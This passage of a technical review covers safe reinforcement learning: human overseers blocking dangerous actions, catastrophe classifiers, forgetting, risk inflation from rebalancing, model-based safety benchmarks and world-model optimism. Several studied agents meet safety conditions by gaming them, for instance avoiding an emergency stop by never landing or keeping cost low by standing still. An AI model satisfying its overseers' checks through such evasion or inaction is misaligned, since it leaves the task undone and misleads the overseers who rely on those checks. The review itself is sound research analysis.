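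This is why they remark that data-efficient agents may sometimes make human labelling take longer. The formula can also be used to estimate how fast an agent can learn before this happens. At one dangerous attempt in 166 frames, the Pong agent would have made about 1,200 attempts in its first 200,000 frames, ten times as many as the classifier needed. An agent that learned ten times as quickly would have made about 120, just enough. One that learned twenty times as quickly would have made about 60, and the overseer would have had to wait another 56 days for the rest. The calculation is rough, since attempts presumably become rarer gradually, but it suggests that faster learning adds nothing to the overseer's time until the agent makes too few early attempts to train the classifier, after which it adds a great deal.

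Learning quickly can also save the overseer time. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can fall off ledges in many different rooms, and the algorithms of 2017 might have needed 100 million frames to reach them all, which would take a person at least a year to watch. A data-efficient agent would reach the distant rooms sooner, so the overseer would see the full range of dangers sooner. Which effect is larger depends on whether the dangers lie at the start of the task, as in Pong, or far into it.

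Saunders and colleagues propose, among other remedies, an agent that seeks out dangers early, while someone is there to block them. This is safe only if the overseer never misses one. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) describes a gentler version for training a construction robot. It reports that human takeovers are typically frequent early in training and then decline. The operator therefore also makes "coverage interventions", which put the robot into rare but low-risk situations, such as a slight misalignment near an opening, and show it how to recover.

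### When people step in

The formula treats every intervention as a label for danger. That was reasonable for overseers who had agreed beforehand on exactly what to block, but people who supervise robots step in for other reasons too. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, recording about 200,000 steps. The quality of the robot's next action, compared with the best one available, was almost the same whether or not the person took over. People tended to intervene when the robot had made no progress for a while or had moved further from completing the task.

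Experience with real robots supports this. *UniIntervene* (2026) suggests that the main problem in such training is slow, unproductive exploration, with catastrophic failure a lesser one. A safety model trained on the overseer's interventions would therefore learn to predict the overseer's impatience as well as danger, and most of its examples might be of impatience.

The absence of an intervention is also ambiguous. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026), an emergency stop prevents a simulated lander from descending too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid the stop learned to stay off the ground. This met the overseer's condition perfectly, but a gentle landing would have too, and the stops gave the agent no reason to prefer either. The paper proposes keeping the agent close to an earlier policy that already has some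 skill at landing.

### Dangers the agent forgets

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but were free to cause catastrophes after the human phase ended. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones, but they never stopped completely. In Pong, the penalty was larger than any reward an agent could earn in a whole game, so a rational agent would have had no reason to keep causing catastrophes.

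One possible explanation was that the agent chose its actions partly at random. Another was that it forgot the danger, since an agent that avoids the zone no longer experiences the penalty. To test these explanations, the researchers counted how often the agent that played under the classifier attempted the forbidden move, with learning on and off, and with the policy either random or always choosing the action it rated highest.

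| Policy | Learning | Attempts per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | on | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Highest-rated action | on | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Random | off | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Highest-rated action | off | 0 (0) |

Without the randomness, the rate rose to about one attempt in 13 episodes while the agent was still learning. The high figure in the second row may arise because an agent that always follows its highest rating repeats a mistake every time as long as the rating is wrong. Switching learning off cut the random policy's rate to a quarter of its previous level and the non-random policy's rate to zero. Long after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a forbidden move still varied between one in a billion and 30%.

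This is good evidence for forgetting, although the result depends on when the agent was frozen. A copy made when the probability was 30% would presumably have done worse. Forgetting also helps the overseer in one way, because the agent keeps producing new examples of danger, but these are accidents unless a classifier blocks them.

A world model doesn't solve the problem. Xu, Liu and colleagues (*Look Before You Leap*, 2021) trained a data-efficient agent with a world model on simulated control tasks and found that it kept causing catastrophes after its performance had levelled off.

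Language models forget in a similar way. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) collected the correct solutions that a model had produced during reinforcement learning. They trained two fresh copies of the original model on these solutions, one in the original order and one in shuffled order. The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and subject. In mathematics, for example, one model ended 7.9 percentage points below its best success rates on the individual problems after training in the original order, and 3.6 points below them after shuffled training. Mixing earlier solutions back in reduced forgetting. The study is about abilities, but the forgetting has the same cause as in Pong, which is that the learner's own changing behaviour determines what it practises.

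### A separate store for failures

If failures disappear from the training data, an obvious remedy is to store them separately. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first version 2016) does this with a safety model called a fear model, which predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. The states just before each catastrophe go into a danger store and the others into a safe store, and every training batch takes half its examples from each. When the agent updates its estimate of an action's value, it subtracts the predicted danger multiplied by a weight.

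They tested it on a toy problem in which a player earns more the higher it stands on a hill but dies if it goes over the edge. A standard agent quickly learned to stay back, but with further training it drifted into always walking uphill and died repeatedly. Every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. In the Atari tests, catastrophes fell in Asteroids but stayed about the same in Seaquest, where the agent earned more points.

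Simply showing a standard agent its stored catastrophes more often did not improve its performance. Early warning seems to have mattered more. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, a fear model that predicted only five steps ahead gave its warning when the pole was already bound to fall. With 20 steps, the warning came in time, and the more successful runs often had predictions of 10% to 50%, which presumably helped the agent tell whether it was moving towards danger or away from it.

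Ju and colleagues use the same kind of store for their four-legged robot, but draw 20% of each batch from the safe examples and 80% from the unsafe ones. On flat ground with disturbances, their critic missed 8% of unsafe episodes, compared with 17% for another method, SafeFall. It also raised false alarms in 7% of safe episodes, compared with less than 2% for SafeFall. Training on more failures would lead to fewer misses and more false alarms, but so would relying on the more pessimistic predictions, which they also do. They report an accuracy of only 62% for both methods, which is hard to reconcile with these low error rates, so the figures are a rough guide at best.

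### How rebalancing inflates risk

Batches with 80% failures also inflate the predicted risks, and a short calculation shows by how much. Suppose a situation has a true risk p, and training counts each failure w times. For every 1 − p safe outcomes, the model then sees w · p failures. A model that fits these data well predicts a risk q with

q / (1 − q) = w · p / (1 − p)

so its odds are w times too high. If failures make up 0.1% of the data, a weight of 999 gives them the same total influence as the safe cases. The predictions then look like this:

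| True risk | Predicted risk with w = 999 |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 99.1% |

Drawing failures more often has the same effect as giving them more weight. If 1% of a robot's moments preceded a fall, batches with 80% failures would multiply the estimated odds of a fall by 396, and a true risk of 0.1% would appear as 28%.

In their Atari experiments, Saunders and colleagues gave dangerous and safe examples equal weight in Space Invaders and Road Runner. This rebalancing did no obvious harm because it keeps the risks in the same order, and they chose the cut-off afterwards, so they didn't need true probabilities. But a delivery robot that has to keep its risk of falling below 1% does need them. If it treated the rebalanced risks in the table as true probabilities, it would refuse even an action with a true risk of 0.01%.

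Designers who know w can simply reverse the calculation:

p = q / (q + w · (1 − q))

They can also train on the original data and lower the cut-off. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a popular method for creating artificial examples of rare cases, recommends this because it blocks the same cases without distorting the probabilities. None of the 71 experimental studies in its sample reported a measure of calibration, so they could easily have missed the distortion. Medical researchers have known about it for some time. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) describes simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues in which rebalancing made simple risk models strongly overestimate the probability of the rare outcome.

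The formula does not hold equally well for every kind of model. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested models built from many decision trees on five public data sets. Discarding common cases until the classes were equal in size raised the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies from 0.052 to 0.186. Weighting the rare cases more heavily raised it only to 0.058. However, in four of the five data sets the rare class made up at least 23% of cases, so the weights were only about 2 or 3. The remaining data set had 34 rare cases.

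Liu found that recalibrating on held-out data repaired the damage caused by artificial examples. For a safety model, this means setting aside some of the failures, which are already scarce. Reversing the formula requires no extra failures, but it works only if the model follows the formula. Xu and colleagues train their agent on equal draws from safe and unsafe stores, then weight the examples to compensate, which should preserve the memory of old failures without inflating the estimated risk.

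### Did the world model improve the labels?

The scarcity of a data-efficient agent's dangerous attempts would be less of a problem if those attempts made better training examples. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) reports such an advantage in a small grid world, an island surrounded by water. A human blocked dangerous moves, and the researchers trained one classifier on data from an agent with a world model and another on data from a model-free agent. In the table, precision is the share of blocked actions that were dangerous, and recall is the share of dangerous actions that the classifier blocked.

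| Labelled steps | Accuracy: world-model / model-free agent | Precision: world-model / model-free agent | Recall: world-model / model-free agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78% / 57% | 69.4% / 53% | 100% / 98% |
| 750 | 85% / 55% | 80% / 52% | 92% / 100% |
| 1,000 | 89% / 78% | 81% / 70% | 100% / 96% |
| 2,000 | 100% / 86% | 100% / 78% | 100% / 100% |

The world-model agent's classifier was more accurate by about 19 percentage points on average. Prakash and colleagues also write that it had the higher average recall, but their figures give 98% for it and 98.5% for the model-free agent's classifier. The two therefore missed dangers about equally often, and the world-model agent's classifier was more accurate because it raised fewer false alarms. The figures imply that about half of the test actions were dangerous. After 500 steps, the model-free agent's classifier blocked roughly 80% of the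 safe actions, while the world-model agent's blocked about 44%.

The world model probably had nothing to do with this. The agent that used it took random actions for 50 episodes to collect data for the model, then planned with the model for 150 episodes before a model-free learner took over. The human labelled the first 25 episodes, up to 1,000 steps, so all of these labels apparently came from random actions. At the same pace, even the 2,000 steps in the last row would fit into the random phase.

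Prakash and colleagues attribute the advantage to a better spread of data, because their agent explored more randomly than the model-free one. On that reading, the study compares a learner that had not yet started to improve with one that had. This would, if anything, support the scarcity hypothesis, because the data became less useful for the classifier once the agent began to learn.

Later in training, the agent with the world model entered the water 100 times without a classifier and 22 times with one. The model-free agent entered it 188 times without a classifier and 157 times with one. The classifiers in these runs were trained on 1,000 steps and had caught 100% and 96% of the dangerous actions in the test. The accidents that still happened suggest that the test contained too few of the situations the agents later got into, which was also the problem in Road Runner.

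### Labelling dangers that never happened

A more hopeful idea from 2017 was that an agent could learn a world model in safe regions and use it to recognise dangers it had never experienced. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested a version of this idea in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, using a simulated arena where an agent had to collect apples without falling off the edge.

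Twenty contractors first spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena and trying not to fall. A world model learned from their recordings to predict what the agent would see after each action. The researchers then used this model to generate short videos of imagined behaviour. For each video, a contractor drew a curve showing how good or bad every moment was, with negative values close to the edge. A second model learned from about 700 of these curves, which took ten hours to draw, to predict the values. The agent used both models to plan.

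Training the new agent involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, including the contractors' own, than training a model-free agent, which fell over 900 times even in the best case. But the new agent collected only two of the three apples on average, while the model-free agent collected all three. When the researchers removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the whole process, including the human feedback, the agent's safety did not change significantly.

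This strongly supports the generalisation hypothesis, because the agent learned to avoid falls from data that contained no falls. It worked because the edge is visible from a distance. The world model only had to draw the edge correctly, and the contractor supplied the knowledge that it was dangerous. The curves also gave graded values, so the agent could learn from nearness to the edge, as SafeOpt learns from a shrinking stability margin. Rahtz and colleagues say this would be harder with a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, because the situation goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly. They suggest that practice with plastic cups might help. The human effort was considerable, and nearly all of it went into covering the safe parts of the arena.

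### Checking an imagined future

Xu and colleagues' method, MBHI, uses a group of classifiers trained on human labels to predict catastrophes while the agent is acting. Before most actions, the agent simulates up to ten steps ahead using a world model that learns along with it. If the classifiers' average predicted probability of catastrophe exceeds a cut-off (96% or 99%, depending on the task) at any of these steps, a planner chooses a different action.

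This helps with dangers that an agent cannot avoid at the last moment, which the Atari experiments deliberately excluded. In one of the five simulated tasks, a puck accelerates so slowly that it needs about a dozen steps to stop from full speed. A classifier that checks only the next move detects the obstacle too late for the puck to avoid it. One-step blocking worked well on the task where the puck could stop at once but failed on the other four. MBHI had almost no catastrophes with either puck and far fewer than one-step blocking on the harder tasks.

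Both methods used the same classifiers, so better recognition of danger cannot explain the difference. Looking ahead probably explains much of it, but MBHI also had a different penalty and an incentive to explore safe, unfamiliar areas. Low counts in these tests also do not always mean that an agent has learned to avoid danger. One model-free agent had few collisions with an obstacle only because it had not learned to walk that far, and its collisions later rose suddenly.

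To get enough examples for the classifiers, Xu and colleagues had to stop the agent from learning too quickly. During human labelling, they hid the penalties for catastrophes from the agent so that it would keep running into the obstacle, and they sometimes started it right beside the obstacle. This deliberately kept the labelling formula's ratio of total observations to dangerous ones low. The classifiers were therefore never tested with only the few failures that a fast learner would have produced. Labelling took about three hours for the simpler tasks and five for a simulated four-legged walker, at about 0.1 seconds per label.

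Another experiment with the puck shows that blocking can leave the agent itself with too few failures to learn from. The researchers let the classifiers block dangerous actions but gave the agent no penalty for attempting them. An agent that knew nothing about the obstacle would hit it in about a quarter of episodes and average 50 points, given 100 points for reaching the target and −100 for a catastrophe. The trained agent scored higher. The researchers attribute this to the classifiers' mistakes, which occasionally let the puck hit the obstacle and so let the agent learn from the collision. With perfect classifiers and no penalty, the agent would have learned nothing about the obstacle and would have been safe only while the classifiers were on.

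## Simulator benchmarks of model-based agents under safety limits

Crashes in a simulator harm nobody, and the software records every one. Researchers can therefore let agents with and without world models fail thousands of times and compare them at any stage of training. These benchmarks give good evidence that agents with a world model need less experience. There is much less evidence on whether an agent's estimates of danger are right, because most studies report only the agent's reward and its safety violations.

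### How an agent learns a limit in imagination

The two-action counterexample came from a study by Shmueli and Shperberg of CA-MAMBA, their method for teams of agents. After each real episode, CA-MAMBA goes through four steps:

1. It stores the episode and notes its total cost.
2. It trains the world model on stored episodes. The model condenses each agent's past observations into a compact internal state and learns to predict the next state, the reward and the cost.
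3. It starts from stored situations and lets the policy act inside the model for 14 steps, while critics estimate the reward and cost that would follow later. The policy then shifts towards actions that turned out better than the critics expected.
4. It adjusts the penalty weight β to the real episode's cost, as in the counterexample.

The score that decides which actions were better is

score = A_R − β · A_C

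A_R is how much more reward an action led to than the critics expected, and A_C is how much more cost, both measured in standard deviations. An action with A_R = 1 and A_C = 2 scores 1 − 2β, so the policy moves towards it while β is below 0.5 and away from it once β is higher. At β = 1, cost and reward count equally.

The second and third steps need no new real experience, which is where the saving comes from.

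### Penalising a crash before it happens

Looking a few steps ahead is enough to avoid many accidents. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) describe a car driving towards a pedestrian. If the car is too fast and too close, it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes at once. They call a state irrecoverable if no failure has happened yet but no action can prevent one. Their method, SMBPO, relies on the assumption that a failure always follows within some number of steps, H*, after the agent enters an irrecoverable state.

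When an imagined run ends in a failure, SMBPO treats the agent as stuck there, losing C points at every step for ever. C must be so large that no reward on the way to the crash can make up for it:

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step, and γ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, an agent ten steps from an inevitable crash can collect up to about 9.6 points before it crashes. A penalty C just above 0.106 per step outweighs that. If the crash were 100 steps away, C would have to exceed 1.73.

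The designers name the failures in advance, such as a robot falling over. On four simulated robots, SMBPO earned at least as much reward as several model-free safe methods, with a fraction of the failures. Without the penalty, the same algorithm also learned quickly but failed more often, so the world model alone did not make the agent safe.

Their safety proof assumes that the model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the real one, and that the agent plans for the worst state in the set. They call a model "calibrated" if its set always includes the real state, which is different from its predicted failure rates matching the observed ones. In the experiments, the agent planned with an average over several models instead, because planning for the worst case probably made it too cautious to explore. The proof therefore doesn't cover the agent they tested.

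Other methods apply this caution to the predicted cost. CAP (Conservative and Adaptive Penalty), also from 2022, adds a margin to each predicted cost, equal to the model's uncertainty times a weight, and adjusts the weight using the real cost. If a model predicts a cost of 0.2 with an uncertainty of 0.1, a weight of 3 raises the prediction to 0.5. LAMBDA, a pessimistic method from the same year, uses a Bayesian world model, which represents uncertainty as a range of plausible models.

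In 2024, SafeDreamer added a cost predictor, a cost critic and a penalty weight to Dreamer, a widely used world-model method. When SafeDreamer trains a policy in imagination, it also sets the penalty weight from imagined cost. The weight will stay too low if the model underestimates cost, which is why CA-MAMBA uses the real cost instead.

### Twenty times less experience

Shmueli and Shperberg tested CA-MAMBA on battles from the strategy game StarCraft, where each agent controls one unit. The safety limit applies to the number of units lost. If any enemies survive the battle, the team's own survivors generally count as lost too, so hiding doesn't help. They used 12 battle maps with two limits each, one of them zero, and compared CA-MAMBA with two model-free methods, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian.

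After 100,000 interactions, CA-MAMBA had a lower average cost than both of them on 23 of the 24 configurations and won more battles on 22. MAPPO-Lagrangian, the stronger of the two, needed a median of 20 times as many interactions to match CA-MAMBA's cost and win rate. The researchers tested only a few multiples, including 10 and 20, so the true median lies between those two. With 50 times the interactions, MAPPO-Lagrangian still had not caught up on five configurations, but it had a lower cost and a higher win rate on 18. The world model therefore made learning faster but did not improve the final result.

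The early comparison is also less of a test of caution than it seems. After 100,000 interactions, each model-free method had yet to win a single battle on 22 configurations. A team that cannot fight loses everyone, so an agent that learns the game faster has a lower cost even if it ignores cost completely. To separate the two effects, Shmueli and Shperberg varied the penalty weight on a map with eight soldiers on each side and a limit of zero:

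| Penalty weight β | Average cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Set from imagined cost (ended at 0.22) | 2.49 | 95% |
| Set from real cost (ended at 0.54) | 2.05 | 95% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

MAPPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 8.00 on this map after the same number of interactions. The agents that ignored cost had a cost of 5.28, so faster learning of the game explains a little under half of CA-MAMBA's advantage. Attention to cost explains the rest.

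Giving the predicted costs the same weight as reward cut the real cost by two thirds, which is evidence that the safety model distinguishes better actions from worse ones. This result doesn't show whether the predicted costs are calibrated, because the method converts costs to standard deviations and so ignores their absolute size.

With a weight of 5, the agents avoided combat until time ran out, and every unit counted as lost. They presumably never practised fighting enough to learn that they could win with few losses. The robot avoided stairs in a similar way, but here avoidance loses the most units.

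No method met a zero-casualty limit after 100,000 interactions. MAPPO-Lagrangian met one after two million, but only on one map. CA-MAMBA met five of the 12 looser limits. It missed the others partly because its penalty weight rises by only 0.00004 for each unit of cost above the limit. For the weight to reach 0.54 on the map in the table, the agents must have built up a total cost of about 13,500 units, and reaching 1 would have taken about 25,000. No one could accept that many losses with real machines. An obvious remedy is to start the weight at 1. On a simulated two-legged robot with a cost limit of 5, this reduced the average cost from 18.2 to 4.0, although results varied a lot between runs.

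### Safer for its skill, but not for its experience

In another test, the more data-efficient agent also had fewer failures. A simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running but incurred a cost whenever it exceeded a speed limit. CA-MAMBA built up a total cost of about 23,000 over one million interactions. MACPO built up about 93,000 over ten million, and its policy still earned less than half as much reward.

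CA-MAMBA, which learned faster than MACPO, was safer for a given level of skill but more dangerous for a given amount of experience. Over the first million interactions, MACPO's episodes hardly ever exceeded the cost limit, because its robot had barely learned to move. CA-MAMBA exceeded the limit by a total of about 14,500, mostly between 600,000 and 900,000 interactions, when its robot was already fast and its penalty weight was still low.

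This complicates the scarcity hypothesis, since a fast learner can also reach the dangerous part of a task sooner. Running faster earns more reward, so the robot keeps returning to the speed limit and gives its cost predictor new examples. The predictor followed the real cost closely. It predicted almost no cost during the first 400,000 interactions, when there was none, and its predictions rose when the real cost did. The delivery robot has no incentive to return to the stairs as long as the lift works.

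### Why the imagined cost is too low

Shmueli and Shperberg's bound on the gap between real and imagined cost combined errors in predicted cost with errors in the predicted next state. They also proved that the gap itself splits exactly into two such parts:

real cost − imagined cost = sum over steps t of γ^t · (B_c + γ · B_V)

B_c is the error in the cost of the current step. B_V is the error in predicting the next state, measured by how much it changes the model's predicted cost from that state on. Both are again averages over the states the real system visits.

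Suppose the delivery robot crosses a wet floor in two steps, and costs are not discounted. The first step has a real expected cost of 0.05, and the model predicts 0.04. On the second step, the robot slides in 30% of cases, at a cost of 1. The model predicts the cost of a slide correctly but predicts a slide in only 20% of cases. The real expected cost is therefore 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35, while the model's estimate is 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24. Errors in the cost predictor account for 0.01 of the 0.11 gap, and errors in the predicted movement account for 0.10.

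CA-MAMBA's errors on the map with eight soldiers had a similar pattern. Over 14 steps, the model predicted a loss of 0.73 units, about a third below the real loss of 1.08. The cost predictor's average error was less than 1% of the real cost, but the predictions of the next state were consistently too favourable. The cost estimates for real situations therefore seem to have been accurate on average, while the predicted battles went better than the real ones.

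For the two-legged robot, the imagined cost was also about a third too low when β was set in the usual way. The two measured errors added up to only a tenth of this gap, so its cause is unclear.

A predictor can also have a small average error and still be bad. On the battle map, the team lost about one unit every 12 steps, so a predictor that gave 0.083 lost units at every step would have an average error of zero but could not tell a deadly step from a harmless one. CA-MAMBA's predictor must be better than that, because raising the penalty weight helped. But Shmueli and Shperberg did not measure how often it recognises the steps on which a unit is lost, and they say this test remains to be done.

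### Low cost from standing still

A robot can keep its safety cost low by barely moving. In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026) placed a simulated four-legged robot in a C-shaped maze, with a cost of 1 for every step too close to a wall and a limit of 25 per episode. SafeDreamer had an average cost of 13, and CUP, a model-free method, averaged 6.8, but neither ever reached the goal. Gorbov and colleagues attribute these low costs mainly to the robot staying where it was. Their own method, ITES, reached the goal in 88% of episodes at a cost of 15.2, so a ranking by cost alone would place it behind the other two.

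*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) contains an even clearer case, involving simulated cars. In one task, the car had to press the correct button while avoiding 14 hazards. An agent with an ordinary safety critic incurred no cost in ten test runs but failed the task every time. The researchers' own agent succeeded every time, but its average cost was 13.6, well above the limit of 5.

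An agent may therefore have a low violation count because it judges danger well or because it has hardly tested its judgement. Success rates help to distinguish the two cases, but only for dangers on the way to the goal.

SafeDreamer had similar trouble when rewards were rare. In a navigation task that gave a reward only at the goal, it scored 0.5, compared with 8.64 for ITES. Gorbov and colleagues attribute this to a reward predictor trained on very few rewarded examples. An agent that cannot predict rewards has no reason to move. Rare costs could presumably make a cost predictor fail in the same way, leaving the agent with no reason to stop.

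### How many hazards the model recognises

ITES is one of the few methods whose safety model has been tested directly. Its high-level policy sets nearby subgoals, and its low-level policy moves the robot to them. A cost model classifies the subgoals, and the positions the world model predicts on the way to them, as safe or unsafe. Before the main training, the robot takes 30,000 random steps to collect initial data for both models.

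After this warm start, the cost model recognised only 20% to 30% of the hazardous states in the maze. Gorbov and colleagues then tracked its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and judged that the model took about 500,000 steps to become competent.

This slow start is probably because the robot in this maze observes its own coordinates and the positions and speeds of its joints, but nothing about the walls. The cost model can't recognise a new wall by its resemblance to an old one, so it has to learn from experience which coordinates are dangerous. In the apple-collecting arena of Rahtz and colleagues, by contrast, the agent could see the edge.

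The F1 score is a limited test. The test data came from another 30,000 random steps, so they cover the places a randomly moving robot reaches, which may not include the far end of the maze. The score also counts only right and wrong classifications, so it does not measure calibration. The predicted risks are probably too high, because Gorbov and colleagues train the cost model on a balanced mix of safe and unsafe states.

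The subgoals also compensate for a weakness of planning in imagination. When the researchers removed the high-level policy in a simpler navigation task and relied on the world model alone, the agent had a much higher cost. It could look only ten steps ahead, because the model's predictions broke down over longer periods. Such an agent would have trouble in any task that breaks SMBPO's assumption that every unavoidable failure follows soon.

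### Maps of predicted danger

Bethell and colleagues went further by comparing predicted danger with actual danger across a whole environment, in which a car had to reach a goal among 20 hazards. They tested three kinds of safety critic. A plain critic learns only from the costs it observes. A conservative critic raises the predicted cost of actions that differ from those in its data, because underestimating danger is worse than overestimating it. Their own Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) raises predictions mainly where it is uncertain, and raises them more where the predicted cost is already above average.

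USC treats an example as uncertain if a small change to it would shift the critic's parameters a lot. It estimates costs for the most uncertain examples from their nearest neighbours, giving closer neighbours more weight. If a neighbour at distance 1 has a cost of 0 and another at distance 3 has a cost of 1, the estimate is 0.25. Like SafeOpt's guarantee, this estimate depends on risk changing smoothly.

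The table gives each critic's error compared with the true cost map:

| Property of the map | Plain critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the predicted cost | 0.58 | 1.95 | 0.10 |
| Contrast between safe and hazardous areas | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| How concentrated the hazards are | 2.50 | 3.02 | 2.16 |

The slope matters because the policy follows it to find safer actions. USC's error was 83% lower than the plain critic's and 95% lower than the conservative critic's. The plain critic underestimated hazards near their edges, while the conservative critic predicted high costs almost everywhere. The conservative critic still had the smallest contrast error, so a critic that greatly exaggerates danger can still separate hazardous areas from safe ones. However, its map gives the policy little guidance on how to get from a hazardous area to a safe one.

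This more accurate map improved safety less than one might hope. On the same task, where the cost limit was 5, USC's average cost during training was 5.05, compared with 5.65 for the plain critic and 5.28 for the conservative one. In ten test runs after training, USC averaged 20.3, the plain critic 31.2 and the conservative critic 27.0. All were far above the limit, and the spread was about as large as the averages. The paper also reports about 40% fewer violations, but that figure compares USC with an agent that had no safety mechanism, on an easier version of the button task. Both other critics had slightly lower costs than USC on that version. USC's advantage was that it earned more reward at a similar cost, as one would expect if its map marked fewer safe areas as dangerous.

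Bethell and colleagues also found that USC's errors in predicted cost were larger where its estimated uncertainty was higher, and they describe the uncertainty as well calibrated. The uncertainty estimates are therefore useful for identifying doubtful predictions, but they don't show how often the agent fails at a given predicted risk.

### Plenty of failures, and the wrong lesson

Agents can misjudge danger even when they have many failures to learn from. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studied robots that learn to reach goals in episodes that end as soon as the robot fails, for example by falling. The standard method in the study, contrastive reinforcement learning, takes a moment from a recorded run and treats a later state from the same run as a goal the robot reached. A run that ends in a fall has few later states, but the method gives them the same total weight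 as the hundreds of later states in a safe run. An action that reaches the goal but makes the robot fall therefore gets about as much credit as one that reaches the goal and keeps the robot upright.

Li and colleagues proved that this can only overestimate the value of reaching a goal. If a run continues for L more steps before a failure, the share of the discounted future that survives is

1 − γ^L

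With γ at 0.99, this is 9.6% for a run that fails after 10 steps and 99.3% for one that lasts 500. The method treats both as 100%, which inflates the short run's contribution about tenfold. Early in training, the stored experience is mostly short runs like this, and the robot can learn to repeat them. The resulting falls come from an error in the expected benefit of an action rather than in a predicted cost.

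Their corrected method, Safe-CRL, trains a small network to predict the surviving share using only whether each run ended in failure. It adds the logarithm of this share to each action's score. For a simulated humanoid that had to walk to a goal, this addition alone raised the average survival time from 114 to 397 steps, out of a possible 1,000. The data already contained the failures, but the agent needed a better way to learn from them.

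The network's predictions rose during training along with survival times in test runs, which suggests that it learned something real. But this shared rise does not show that the predictions are calibrated, and the test runs cover only the current policy's behaviour. The training also favours optimistic predictions, because it assumes that a robot that reaches the time limit without a failure would have survived from then on. For a state 100 steps before the limit, this assumption determines 37% of the labels.

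### Disagreement before a failure

A safety model that is wrong about unfamiliar states does less harm if the agent can detect that they are unfamiliar. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) found a possible sign of this in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*. They first trained a safety policy in simulation to keep a system stable, along with several critics that estimate how long the system would need to return to stability. A separate policy then learned to reach goals, and the safety policy took over whenever the critics predicted that recovery would take too long or that the system would come too close to failure.

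In 12 runs with a cart that balances a pole, the number of failures ranged from 0 to 27. Most of the difference came from the initial safety training. One safety policy had no failures in any of its three runs, while another had more than 25 in its worst run. With stricter thresholds for taking over, there were no failures, but the cart reached far fewer goals.

Every failure happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the critics had detected the danger, but too late. In a failed episode that the researchers present as typical, the critics disagreed strongly just before the failure. The researchers suggest that the safety policy had little training in such states, and propose having it take over earlier when the critics disagree. This warning would be easy to compute, but judging its reliability would also require counting how often critics disagree without a failure, and how often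 they agree and are all wrong.

### Testing the states an agent avoids

None of the six studies (SMBPO, CA-MAMBA, ITES, USC, Safe-CRL and the balancing cart) reports among its main results whether predicted risks match real failure rates in states that the trained agent avoids. The cost maps of Bethell and colleagues come closest, because they include hazards whether or not the car drives into them, but they measure the shape of the predicted cost in a single task, not how often failures occur.

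The missing test is fairly easy to run in a simulator. Researchers could place the trained agent in a state it avoids, force it to take the action it predicts is dangerous, let its own policy continue from there, and count the failures. With 100 restarts, they could measure a true risk of 5% with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, easily precise enough to show that a prediction of 75% is wrong. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues already start their simulator from arbitrary states to train the safety policy, and could test its critics the same way.

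## Robot world models trained mostly on success

Testing dangerous moves is much harder with a physical robot than in a simulator, because every trial can break something and someone has to reset the scene. Engineers therefore train physical robots' world models mainly on existing recordings, most of which show a robot completing its task.

People record demonstrations for robots to imitate, and a dropped cup is no use for that. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that failures in robot datasets are sparse, filtered out or missing altogether. A world model trained on curated demonstrations may therefore have no accidents to learn from, while even a fast learner has its early ones.

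### How optimism arises

Most of the world models in this section generate video. Given a camera image and a sequence of motor commands, they produce a short film of what the robot and the objects around it will do. Yang and colleagues suggest that such a prediction combines how similar scenes usually continue with how the commands change that:

p(video | image, commands) ∝ p_prior(video | image) · p_residual(video | image, commands)

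Suppose 95% of the recordings that start with a gripper above a cup end with the cup on the shelf, and the other 5% end with it dropped. The model is now given commands that close the gripper too loosely, and it has learned that such commands are four times as likely when the cup is dropped as when it is delivered. The odds of success are then 95 × 1 to 5 × 4, so the model still predicts success with a probability of 83%. Yang and colleagues call this tendency to predict success for failing actions "optimism bias".

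Their benchmark, MiraBench, measures it by keeping the starting image of a successful run and altering the commands in one of six ways: the robot grips too weakly, releases too early, lets the object slip on the way, shakes on contact, tilts its wrist or overshoots its approach. Some models take written instructions instead of motor commands, and for these the instruction describes the failure. An AI judge then looks at seven late frames of the generated video and decides by majority whether they show the expected failure. On held-out samples, the benchmark's judges agreed with human raters more than 85% of the time.

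| World model | Normal tasks completed in the video | Failures shown when the action should fail |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14% | 48.7% |
| The same, after training on a humanoid robot's recordings | 92% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 18% | 12.8% |
| The same, after training on the humanoid's recordings | 92% | 12.8% |
| Happy Horse (written instructions) | 96% | 56.4% |
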